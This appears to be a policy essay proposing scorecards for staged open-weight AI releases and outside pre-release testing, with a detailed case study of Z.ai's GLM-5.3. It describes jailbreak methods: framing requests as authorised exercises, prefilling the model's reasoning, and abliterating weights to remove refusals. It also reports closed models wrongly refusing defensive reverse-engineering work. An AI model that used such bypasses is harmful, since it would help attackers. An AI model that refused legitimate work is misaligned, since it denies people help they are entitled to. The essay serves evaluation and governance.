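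The length of the lead also depends on who is waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the welfare effects of open-weight release, measures delay separately for each actor. A state that can train its own models loses little when a developer withholds one, but a small criminal group may have to wait until somebody else publishes. But Tse and colleagues point out that weaker groups do not need to do the technical work themselves, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone to run.

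Defenders of credit have several replies to the argument from marginal risk. One is that comparison with existing models is a "moving target", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If ten releases in a row each added 5% to the risk that came before, every developer could call its own contribution small, but total risk would rise by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about accumulating risk, though it doesn't include a calculation.

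This reply is true, but it supports a rule for many developers at once and does not make any single stage more valuable. A scorecard covering all of them can provide some of that pressure, since each developer is more likely to wait if it expects the others to lose points for not waiting.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, count what is lost by not releasing a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. People can discover such dangers only by using the model, and a staged release lets them do so before the weights are out. A low estimate of marginal risk is a good reason to keep the stage short, but a weaker reason to skip it when the model can do something new.

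### What the delay costs

Seger and colleagues name two drawbacks of staged-release impact testing. Competitors can take market share while the developer waits, unless regulation makes everyone wait, and people who would benefit from the model get it later. A rater of safety practice need not give lost revenue much weight, although it does affect s, because an expensive wait is harder to extend.

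The harm to defenders deserves more weight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes a July 2026 letter from more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, who argued that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to the attackers'. It also reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models refused to help with the reverse engineering because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

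Supporters of staging reply that defenders can have access first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small group of trusted organisations before the public. But this helps only the defenders the developer picks, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that early access to a heavily filtered service would not be enough. During a stage, security partners need a version that will do security work. Offering them one lowers D and raises B.

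Researchers also lose out when they can't get a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research on interpretability, security and safety is impossible without them, and that developers' filters can hinder even harmless projects, such as simulating online conversations, including abusive ones. Closed developers also retire models regularly, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce. Thinking Machines gives a good example of what the field has learned from open weights, the finding that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activations. Researchers could only find this because they had the weights.

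How much a release stage limits outside researchers depends on their field. According to Seger and colleagues, people who design evaluations can often work through an API, whereas alignment research usually requires fine-tuning and interpretability research needs full or nearly full access. A developer can give a few of these researchers the weights early. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model without holding a copy. Neither arrangement reaches everyone, but two weeks of partial access is a small loss compared with the years researchers will have to study the published model. Withholding the weights permanently is a far greater loss, and a rater should not treat it like a short delay.

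Duration also matters because each week of delay adds to the loss but does not necessarily add findings. If D is 5 a week, the loss is 10 for a two-week hold and about 195 for a nine-month one. With p at 5% and s at 50%, the nine-month hold breaks even only if H is at least about 7,800. A short stage with people assigned to look for problems is worth more than a long one without them, unless testers keep finding problems throughout.

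### Whom the credit would reward

One objection is that credit would reward companies for being rich or closed. Staged release requires servers and staff to vet applicants and monitor use. Özcan and colleagues, who favour staging, acknowledge that it requires continuing investment. A company that already sells access to its models can run a preview at little extra cost, while a university group may have nothing but a download link, so the company would get credit for having a product.

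Limiting credit to highly capable models removes much of this problem, because few poor groups train such models. In 2023 Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a new foundation model cost $10 million to $100 million, and they expected this to rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Any developer who can pay that can also afford to host a model for a few weeks. The exception is a small group that further trains somebody else's open-weight model in a dangerous direction, which can be cheap. That group can still send a checkpoint to an outside specialist before publishing, so a rater should accept this as an alternative to a hosted preview. Government testing is not always an alternative, because not every developer can get it.

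The worry that credit would favor closed developers is harder to resolve. If points go to whoever restricts access, a company that never publishes weights will get them all automatically. Yet Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safer, because the safeguards on hosted models fail too. They also cite the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that major open-model developers tended to be more transparent than their closed competitors. A scorecard that rewards restriction but not transparency would therefore compare open and closed developers incorrectly.

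Incentives can also reward labs for opening a model after it has been tested. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that US labs could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The weakness is the schedule, because a lab with a date to meet has a reason to hope that the evaluators find nothing. A rater can use the idea without the schedule by giving credit for the steps a developer takes before publishing the weights, and leaving companies that don't publish weights out of that item.

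### Four ways to score it

A rater who accepts some of these arguments still has to choose a form of credit. The table applies a hypothetical five-point item to four developers. A model counts as "leading" if it is more capable than any model people can already download in a dangerous field such as cyber offence, and "weaker" otherwise.

| Option | Leading model, staged | Leading model, published at once | Weaker model, staged | Weaker model, published at once |
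|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit only above a capability level | +5 | 0 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Credit that can replace other points | Up to +5 | 0 | Up to +5 | 0 |
| Deduction for skipping the step | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Giving no credit is simple, and it keeps developers from earning points for steps taken only for show. It is the right choice for a rater who thinks s is close to zero across the industry. But it gives a developer who withheld a dangerous model for a month while specialists tested it the same score as one who released it immediately.

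Giving credit only above a capability level follows H most closely. It matches the proposal by Tse and colleagues, which sets lighter duties for models well below the frontier and more demanding ones for models at or beyond it. They measure the frontier by closed models, whereas Thinking Machines compared Inkling mainly with existing open-weight models. The open-weight comparison is usually better for this purpose, because a closed model whose developer monitors its users is less useful to an attacker than one the attacker can run in private. But a model no more capable than its competitors can still add risk if it runs on much cheaper hardware.

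The drawback is that a developer can be rated below the level by testing badly. A rater should therefore go by what the model can do after adversarial fine-tuning. If nobody has tested that, a model whose general abilities match those of the best downloadable models should count as above the level until someone shows otherwise.

Scorecards built for closed models are unfair to open-weight developers, who cannot earn some of the points. Letting credit for staged release replace those points reduces the unfairness, because a careful developer can earn some of them back. But a two-week preview with good monitoring is not equivalent to years of monitoring, so the replacement should be partial. The credit should also not replace points for tests that the developer could have run but did not. Otherwise a company could skip adversarial fine-tuning and make up the lost points with a public preview,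 which cannot show what that testing would.

Deducting points for not staging a release treats staging as a duty. The main advantage is that developers of weaker models and closed developers lose nothing by not staging weights. The disadvantage is that the rater has to be confident that a stage would have done more good than harm, and the formula shows how easily it can fail to. A developer whose model leads by six weeks might be right to publish at once, particularly if defenders need the model during a wave of attacks.

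The best default is therefore to give credit for these steps only above a certain capability level, and to let that credit partly replace the points that no open-weight developer can earn. A deduction makes sense only when the developer's or an outside evaluator's tests show that the model is clearly ahead of anything available for download in a dangerous field, and the developer published the weights the same day without letting anyone outside examine the model first.

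## Scoring a staged release

A rater who credits staging only for highly capable models still has to distinguish a release staged for safety from a slow product launch. The two look alike from outside because in both cases the model appears on the developer's service some weeks before its weights are released. The four tests below, worth one point each, help to tell them apart. This scoring scheme is an illustration, not an existing standard.

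| Test | One point | Half a point | No point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The weights stay with the developer, or with a few recipients who do not leak them, and the developer can see and cut off other use | Many approved people hold the weights, and no copy is known to have leaked | The weights leak during the stage, or anyone who fills in a form gets them |
| Purpose | Before the stage begins, the developer publishes a safety reason and says which findings would delay or stop the release | It publishes a safety reason without such conditions | It gives no safety reason, or gives one only afterwards |
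| Time | The stage is long enough for the work the developer named | The stage is long enough for part of that work | The developer named no work, or the stage is too short for any of it |
| Consequence | The developer publishes the results, and either changes the release because of them or compares them with conditions it set beforehand | It does one of these without the other | It does neither |

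The gate test is whether the developer keeps control of the model, regardless of how many people use it. A service open to anyone with a credit card can therefore pass. A gated download can fail even with strict vetting, as LLaMA's did when its weights leaked. A leak ends the stage, so a rater should count the stage's length only up to the leak.

A developer has to publish its reason and conditions before the stage starts, because afterwards any developer can describe its release as conditional on tests that the model happened to pass. GPT-2 would get half a point for purpose, since OpenAI named its fears but set no stopping rule. A condition can be specific enough for outsiders to check without containing a number, as in "We will wait if a partner gets a working browser exploit out of the model."

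The time test relies on the developer's own account of the work to be done, so a developer could pass easily by naming only work that takes a day. The rater should therefore compare the named work with the danger the developer described. If the work leaves out the obvious defence against that danger, the stage should get at most half a point.

A developer can pass the consequence test without changing its release, as long as outsiders can see the results of its testing and what would have happened if they had been worse. If passing required a change, a developer that thoroughly tested a safe model would score worse than one that found a serious problem at the last moment.

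### What Z.ai announced

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best recent case for trying out the tests, because the company gave a safety reason for holding back the weights. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, two months after its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training, which is further training of the base model on solved examples and through trial and error.

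The launch post described the model's cyber skills as useful to defenders but also a clear risk, and gave that as the reason for the two-week hold. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED report that ChinaTechNews reprinted, quotes the post's conclusion: "We are therefore taking a staged approach to release."

Z.ai published these scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

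| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 (two-hour / six-hour budget) | 105 / 130 | 29 / 39 | 36 / 70 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

The figures come from Z.ai's own Hugging Face model card, *GLM-5.3*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model at the time. The last two columns are closed American models. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute the Fable 5 figures to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. They note that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results.

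CyberGym measures a narrower skill than the headlines suggested. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze, each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks concerns a known bug. The model has to produce an input that makes the program crash detectably, which is easier than finding a new flaw. The result also depends heavily on how much the model is told about the bug beforehand. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, the same system solved 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

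ExploitBench covers 41 bugs in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for 16 steps on the way from a crash to control of the program, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is the average share of the steps it completed, not the share of bugs it fully exploited. ExploitGym is a larger set of tasks in which the model must develop a working attack.

The important comparison for a rater is with Kimi K3, because people could already download it. GLM-5.3 led it by only 4.5 points on CyberGym but by 22 points on ExploitBench, and solved almost three times as many ExploitGym tasks in the shorter budget. The added danger was mainly that GLM-5.3 was better at turning flaws into attacks. Although the scores came from the developer, they were reason enough to treat the model as leading and to score its staged release.

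Later outside tests supported this. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's own restricted Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government institute, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then and put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

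### Who could use it during the hold

On launch day, Nathan Lambert wrote in *GLM-5.3*, a post in his AI newsletter Interconnects, that people could already use the model through Z.ai's coding subscription and that API access would come soon. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Accounts of the launch often describe GLM-5.3 as available only to trusted partners, which is therefore only partly right.

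Z.ai's restriction was narrower. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a tiered rollout in which only vetted security partners could use the sensitive exploit features, under a "trusted access" programme, while ordinary subscribers got the model with its safeguards on. The hold therefore combined a public preview, restricted access to some functions and a delay before the weights came out.

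The partners are harder to identify. A demonstration page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces a Google Form for organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology that wanted to work with the model, but it lists no partners and seems to be a third party's copy. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs in websites, but did not say whether Vercel was a selected partner.

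The best clue to who had early access to GLM-5.3 is a public register of software flaws that Z.ai opened on the same day, which credits the organisations that submitted them. noze found that the company Clouditera Security had submitted 1,364 of the 2,436 entries (56%), a laboratory at Tsinghua University 325, one at Nankai University 212, and the security company NSFOCUS 205. These four account for 86% of the register and are plausible partners, but an organisation could have submitted flaws without early access, or had early access without submitting any.

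The gate test does not depend on these names. Z.ai kept the weights to itself and could monitor and block anyone using the service. On 18 August, noze checked Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope and did not find the weights. No leak during the hold has been reported, so GLM-5.3 gets the full point. The missing names matter more for the outside testing credit, because nobody can judge whether an unnamed tester is independent.

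### A reason without a stopping rule

The reason Z.ai gave in its model card was that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, with the largest gains in the later steps of an attack. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company seems to have been surprised by how far the skill carried over from finding flaws to exploiting them.

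Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated. He praised the justification on launch day, before anyone outside the lab could know what the delay would produce.

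Z.ai promised the weights "in two weeks after launch" but did not say what its partners would have to find for that to change. Tse and colleagues later wrote that publication depended on finishing the evaluations, but a later account cannot count as a condition set beforehand. Z.ai therefore earns half a point for purpose.

While the hold lasted, Z.ai was also the only company that could sell access to GLM-5.3. eWeek quotes Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, calling the firm's commercial footing "completely unsustainable", so two weeks without rival hosts may have been welcome. The safety reason may still be true, but the delay alone cannot prove it, because Z.ai also had a commercial reason to wait.

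### Two weeks and 2,436 flaws

Sources disagree about when the hold ended. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, dates the release of the weights to 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. A second noze article, also titled *GLM-5.3* (2026), dates it to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. The hold lasted either 11 or 14 days, and the difference does not affect the score.

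Z.ai listed two tasks for that period, completing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Two weeks is short for a security assessment but not unreasonable. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. CAISI lacked the head start a developer has with its own model, and it assessed general capabilities as well as cyber ones. A few partners concentrating on cyber misuse could have learned a good deal in 11 days.

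Repairing software takes much longer, and there was a lot to repair. Z.ai's register, the Security Disclosure Ledger, contained 2,436 findings across 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, when noze read it on 18 August. Of these, 1,097 were rated critical or high in severity. The register gave public details of 53 findings (2.2%) and kept the rest secret under embargo.

Under responsible disclosure, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps manage such disclosures in the United States, allows 45 days by default. If Z.ai and its partners had reported every flaw on 14 August, the 45-day period would have ended on 28 September and the 90-day period on 12 November. A 14-day hold covers 31% of the shorter period and 16% of the longer one.

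This comparison may be too harsh on Z.ai. The findings came from its GLM models in general, so older models may have found many of the flaws, and some maintainers may have had notice well before August. Some embargoed flaws may already be fixed, since maintainers sometimes ship a fix before anyone publishes the details. Some findings may also not matter. CyberGym describes a search for new flaws that produced 759 crashes, from which manual checks confirmed 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities. At that rate, the register's 2,436 entries would contain only about 29 such flaws, though its severity ratings make it unlikely that the entries are equally unchecked.

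Even so, Z.ai gave the public a tool at least as good as the ones that had found these flaws. Ten days earlier, the details of 98% of the flaws were still secret. An attacker could use the tool to find them without the register. Maintainers could use the hold to repair flaws before attackers found them, and Z.ai offered some help through a code-scanning service called OpenVuln and a programme to audit selected open-source projects. But a volunteer who maintains a small project may not even read a report within two weeks, let alone write, test and publish a repair.

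Users are still at risk after a fix is published, because they have to install it and attackers can learn from it where to look. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability. Kumari reports that the model combined them into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. A hold meant to protect ordinary users would have to include time for updates to reach them.

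GLM-5.3 therefore gets half a point on the time test. The hold was plausibly long enough for a focused assessment, which Z.ai listed as work for that period, but too short for the repairs. Z.ai did not list the repairs as work for the hold, but it presented them as the main benefit of having such a model. Waiting for all 2,436 repairs would have been unreasonable, since a single neglected project could have blocked the release for months. Waiting 45 days after telling maintainers about the most severe flaws would have been easier to defend, as long as no comparable model became available for download in the meantime.

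### What the hold changed

It is unclear what Z.ai's "hardening" consisted of. Baptista and Chen list three layers of protection that the company said it had added by launch day: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. There was room for improvement, since CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits when it worked through a task in many steps. But Z.ai listed these layers at the start of the hold, and has not said which of them it improved over the following two weeks.

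Refusal training is the only one of these layers included in the weights, and Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once it was released.

Anthropic's tests after the release show that GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to bypass. The model refused a direct malicious request, but when the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, it complied 64% of the time. When they wrote the opening of its private reasoning for it, which someone running the weights can easily do, the figure rose to 92%. They also made an "abliterated" copy by altering the weights to suppress refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, this cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model kept most of its other abilities. Other developers had published their own modified versions within days of the release.

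Even if Z.ai spent the whole delay before release improving the model's refusals, that would have helped users of its service but done almost nothing to stop a determined attacker. Work that stays useful after release would have been more valuable, such as fixing other people's software, testing a copy of the model with the refusals removed, or leaving some of the dangerous capabilities out of the published model.

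Z.ai published no sign of any of this with the weights. Its model card details how it ran the benchmarks but includes no partner findings, no security assessment results and no test under adversarial fine-tuning. Its cyber scores match those announced on 14 August to the decimal. Each CyberGym score comes from a single run, and a repeat run of the same model would usually differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, so the card almost certainly repeats the launch figures. A reader cannot tell whether Z.ai changed the model during the hold without testing it again or published the checkpoint it already had.

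The licence is the one visible difference from GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the permissive MIT licence. noze reports that the new terms are almost the same, except that a company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model. It makes sense to apply conditions to large hosts, but the clause exempts smaller ones, where a malicious user is more likely to go, and Z.ai alone decides what the review covers. The clause is at least as useful for keeping the largest cloud companies from undercutting Z.ai as it is for safety, and nothing connects it to a finding from the hold.

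GLM-5.3 gets no point on the consequence test, so its total is two out of four. Z.ai could still earn half a point on that test by publishing what its partners found, even in summary.

Commentators disagreed less about the two-week hold than about what followed it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would probably speed up attacks considerably. Rauch expected the model to be very useful for defensive work because it was cheap. Lambert called the release "another step towards the inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. Brockman's company sells closed models and Rauch's buys cheap ones, so both had an interest in their views. None of the three claimed that the hold itself had made anyone safer, and so far there is little evidence that it did.

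### The smaller model that came out first

Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model. People had already been using it under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, without knowing who had made it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had confirmed the model's identity and published its weights under the MIT licence while the larger model's weights were still on hold.

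This has the same form as the GPT-2 release, and it could have worked as an extra stage. Outsiders could have altered Flash, removed its refusals and measured what it could do, and Z.ai could have used their results when deciding about the full model. But noze found no GLM-5.3 model of any size on Z.ai's Hugging Face page on 18 August, so at most ten days separated the two releases. Anthropic's exploit with Flash became public around the beginning of October, more than a month too late to influence Z.ai's decision.

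The early release of Flash also weakens the case that the hold kept dangerous skills out of circulation, because an attacker who mainly wanted to exploit known flaws in unpatched software did not need to wait for the full model. Flash is less capable, though, and the Anthropic experiment started from flaws that were already public, while the full model had found new ones in the same tests. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, against 94,403 for GLM-5.3, according to noze.

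A rater should score the most dangerous model in a family and check whether a smaller relative came out earlier without a hold. If the smaller model could do much of what the developer said it feared, the time test should count only the days before the smaller model's release. The evidence does not establish this for Flash. One successful exploit shows that Flash could do some of what the developer feared, but nobody has published a full comparison with the larger model.

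### Previews with a commercial reason

Many developers offer a model on their own service before publishing its weights, and don't claim to do so for safety. They may want income before other companies can host the model, feedback from users, or time to finish the software that people need to run it. Mistral planned to offer Mistral Large 4 on its service on 6 October 2026 and publish the weights on 27 October. Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and publish the weights on 4 November. A rater should replace these planned dates with the actual ones before scoring either release.

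On these schedules, Mistral's preview would last 21 days, 50% longer than the longer estimate of Z.ai's hold. A scorecard that counted days would rank it above GLM-5.3, even though a release schedule doesn't give a safety reason for the delay. Unless the launch documents give one, each of these previews would pass the gate test if the weights stayed secure, but fail the other three tests. The time test has nothing to measure if the developer names no work for the preview period, and there are no results to publish if it states no question to answer.

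A hosted preview that the developer did not plan as a safety check seems to deserve one point out of four, because the developer could still withhold the weights if something alarming happened. It should earn no more than that, because nearly every company with a hosted product could get the point without changing anything.

A developer can turn a commercial preview into a safety stage with little extra work. Before the preview starts, it would have to publish what it will look for, who will look, and what would delay the release of the weights. Afterwards, it would publish a page on the findings. A developer with a confidential reason for the delay, such as an unrepaired flaw, could describe the problem in general terms and give the details later. A rater should not infer a hidden safety reason from the length of the wait.

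### Opening a model after its successor

xAI, for example, released the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after the model launched and after Grok 3 and Grok 4 had succeeded it.

An old flagship seldom counts as a leading model, so its developer usually neither gains nor loses points.

The exception is a model that the developer opens too early. AISI, the UK government institute, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model AISI had tested by then, which matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

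These figures give a rough rule for a former flagship that was among the best closed models at its launch. If its developer publishes the weights after three months, the model is probably still ahead of every other open-weight model, and the release needs the same scrutiny as that of a new model. After a year, it is probably behind the best open-weight models. Between four and seven months, a rater needs test results, because the answer depends on the skill. The gap between closed and open-weight models is also shrinking, so a former flagship loses its lead sooner than it did in 2025.

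A developer can also earn credit by publishing the old model's misuse record with the weights. Under the consequence test, this could earn half a point for a model that still leads in a dangerous field. To get the purpose point as well, the developer would have to state its rule in advance, for example that it will publish the weights only once an equally capable model is available for download. A general promise to open older models later does not count, because the release date then depends on when the successor is ready to sell.

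## Scoring outside access before the weights are public

Outside access before release needs its own score because a developer can stage a release without it. A developer can also invite testers but give them too little to work with. Each of the four tests below is worth one point. Like the tests for staging, they are an illustration, not an existing standard.

| Test | One point | Half a point | No point |
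|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Testers can fine-tune the model themselves or examine the full weights | Testers get a version that the developer has altered, for example to remove its refusals | Testers get only the ordinary service, or the developer does not say what they got |
| Time | At least 20 working days on a near-final checkpoint | 10 to 19 working days | Fewer than 10 working days, or the developer does not say |
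| Independence | Testers can publish without the developer's approval, and a neutral body or an open call decided who they were | The developer chose the testers, but they publish their own account, even if it approves the text | Only the developer reports what the testers found |
| Consequence | The developer says beforehand which findings would delay or change the release, and afterwards publishes the findings and its response | It does one of these without the other | It does neither |

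If several testers had different access, the rater should score the access given to those who tested the most dangerous field. Having many people check whether a model insults its users does not make up for having no biologist test it.

A developer can pay its outside testers and still earn the independence point, because somebody has to pay for weeks of skilled work. A rater should ask whether the fee or the next contract depends on a favorable result, and whether the tester sells the developer anything else.

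A finding about safeguards leads to different remedies for open and closed models, so the consequence test needs some care. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the testing organisation FAR.AI reports that it got past all the real-time safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, and that OpenAI was able to address the weakness in time. Those safeguards ran on OpenAI's service, so one repair protected everybody. For an open-weight model, the useful findings are those that could make the developer delay release, remove a capability from the model or keep the weights private.

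### Why depth counts for more with open weights

Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals after release, so testing only the version that refuses understates the risk. OpenAI criticizes earlier open-weight releases for this, because their developers mostly estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how misleading a shallow test can be. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After adversarial fine-tuning, the same model outscored the experts. A tester with access only to the ordinary service would have reported an excellent safety result that did not hold for anyone willing to alter the model.

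In cybersecurity, by contrast, the ordinary gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, and adversarial fine-tuning raised its score on the professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. A tester using the ordinary version would have measured a score close to the fine-tuned model's. So a rater can ask how often the model refused the test questions. A test through the ordinary service provides very little evidence if the model refused many of them and more if it refused none, though nobody knows how much fine-tuning would add until someone tries it.

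Testers learn something different from each deeper level of access. They can use a version without refusals to see what the model can already do, and fine-tuning to see what an attacker could teach it. With the full weights, they can also choose their own methods and study the model's internal workings. Thinking Machines similarly says that hosted fine-tuning makes worse misuse possible than a service that only answers requests does, and cites *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che and colleagues (2025).

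Developers can reasonably object that deep access makes a leak more likely. For a closed model, a leak could destroy the business. A developer that plans to publish the weights in a month would lose much less from a leak, so it has a weaker excuse for refusing. But after a leak, it could no longer cancel the release if the testers found something alarming. Letting a few testers work on the developer's own machines avoids most of this risk.

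A fine-tuning test also depends on whose efforts it imitates. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Zhang argues that developers should specify such assumptions before they test, as medical researchers register a trial plan, and proposes six attributes for doing so:

- technical sophistication
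- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

This matters for scoring because tests against a lone amateur and tests against a well-funded group could both be labeled "adversarial fine-tuning".

Even the deepest test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small and its tools simple, and that a better effort might have got more out of the model. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A full point for depth should therefore mean only that the testers had a fair chance of finding a problem.

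### How long testers get

Most published access times concern closed models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the times that developers and evaluators had disclosed, with quotations from their documents. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so a rater should check any figure against the original document before relying on it. The last column below gives the number of weekdays, counted from the dates or periods given.

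| Model | Tester | Disclosed time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days | About 5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release | About 15, or up to 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
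| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

The non-profit METR measures what AI systems can do without human help, and the non-profit SecureBio works on biological risks. Only METR's work on GPT-5 would earn any points on the time test. It would earn half a point for three weeks of work, or a full point if METR kept its access until the release, but it is unclear whether it did.

Short access can leave testers with nothing to report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time. Anthropic would still get credit on a scorecard that only records whether a developer used outside testers.

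Published figures for the length of outside access are also hard to compare. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR gives three weeks. Google described outside access to Gemini 1.5 Pro as lasting "a number of weeks". Outside testers had access to GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI released the model in May. Only the first two and a half months of testing could have influenced the release, and testers spent them on several snapshots from different stages of training. A rater should count only days of access to a near-final checkpoint before the weights become public.

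Testers with early access may still run out of time to test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that it did.

The time test's 20-day threshold comes from two published documents. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to miclchen, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, describes the same number as often necessary for substantially novel systems. Testers could reasonably need less time for a model that differs little from one they have already examined.

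For systemic risks, signatories to the Code should also have qualified independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, and for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call, but could not appoint one.

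Both exceptions are sensible but open to abuse. Under the first, the developer itself compares its model with an earlier one, and open-weight developers already tend to argue that their models add little to existing risk. A rater should give no outside-access points to a developer that uses this exception, since nobody outside tested the model. A developer that published a call for testers and got no suitable reply has a better case, and the rater could leave the item unscored.

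### What outsiders reviewed before gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in 2025, but only the second delay was for safety. The company had planned a June release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off for "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). In July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again, with no new date, for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, explaining the caution: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the weights on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), so the safety delay lasted about three weeks.

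The worst-case study described earlier was OpenAI's main evidence for the release. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI names three outside reviewers of the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a co-author of studies on AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the study, non-public details of its data and testing methods, and a one-hour question session with the researchers.

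In its own account of the review, METR (2025) lists its materials as the draft, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. They do not include access to gpt-oss itself. METR was checking whether OpenAI had designed its experiment well, which is useful but differs from running the experiment. A rater should count such a review as support for the developer's own tests and give no depth points for it.

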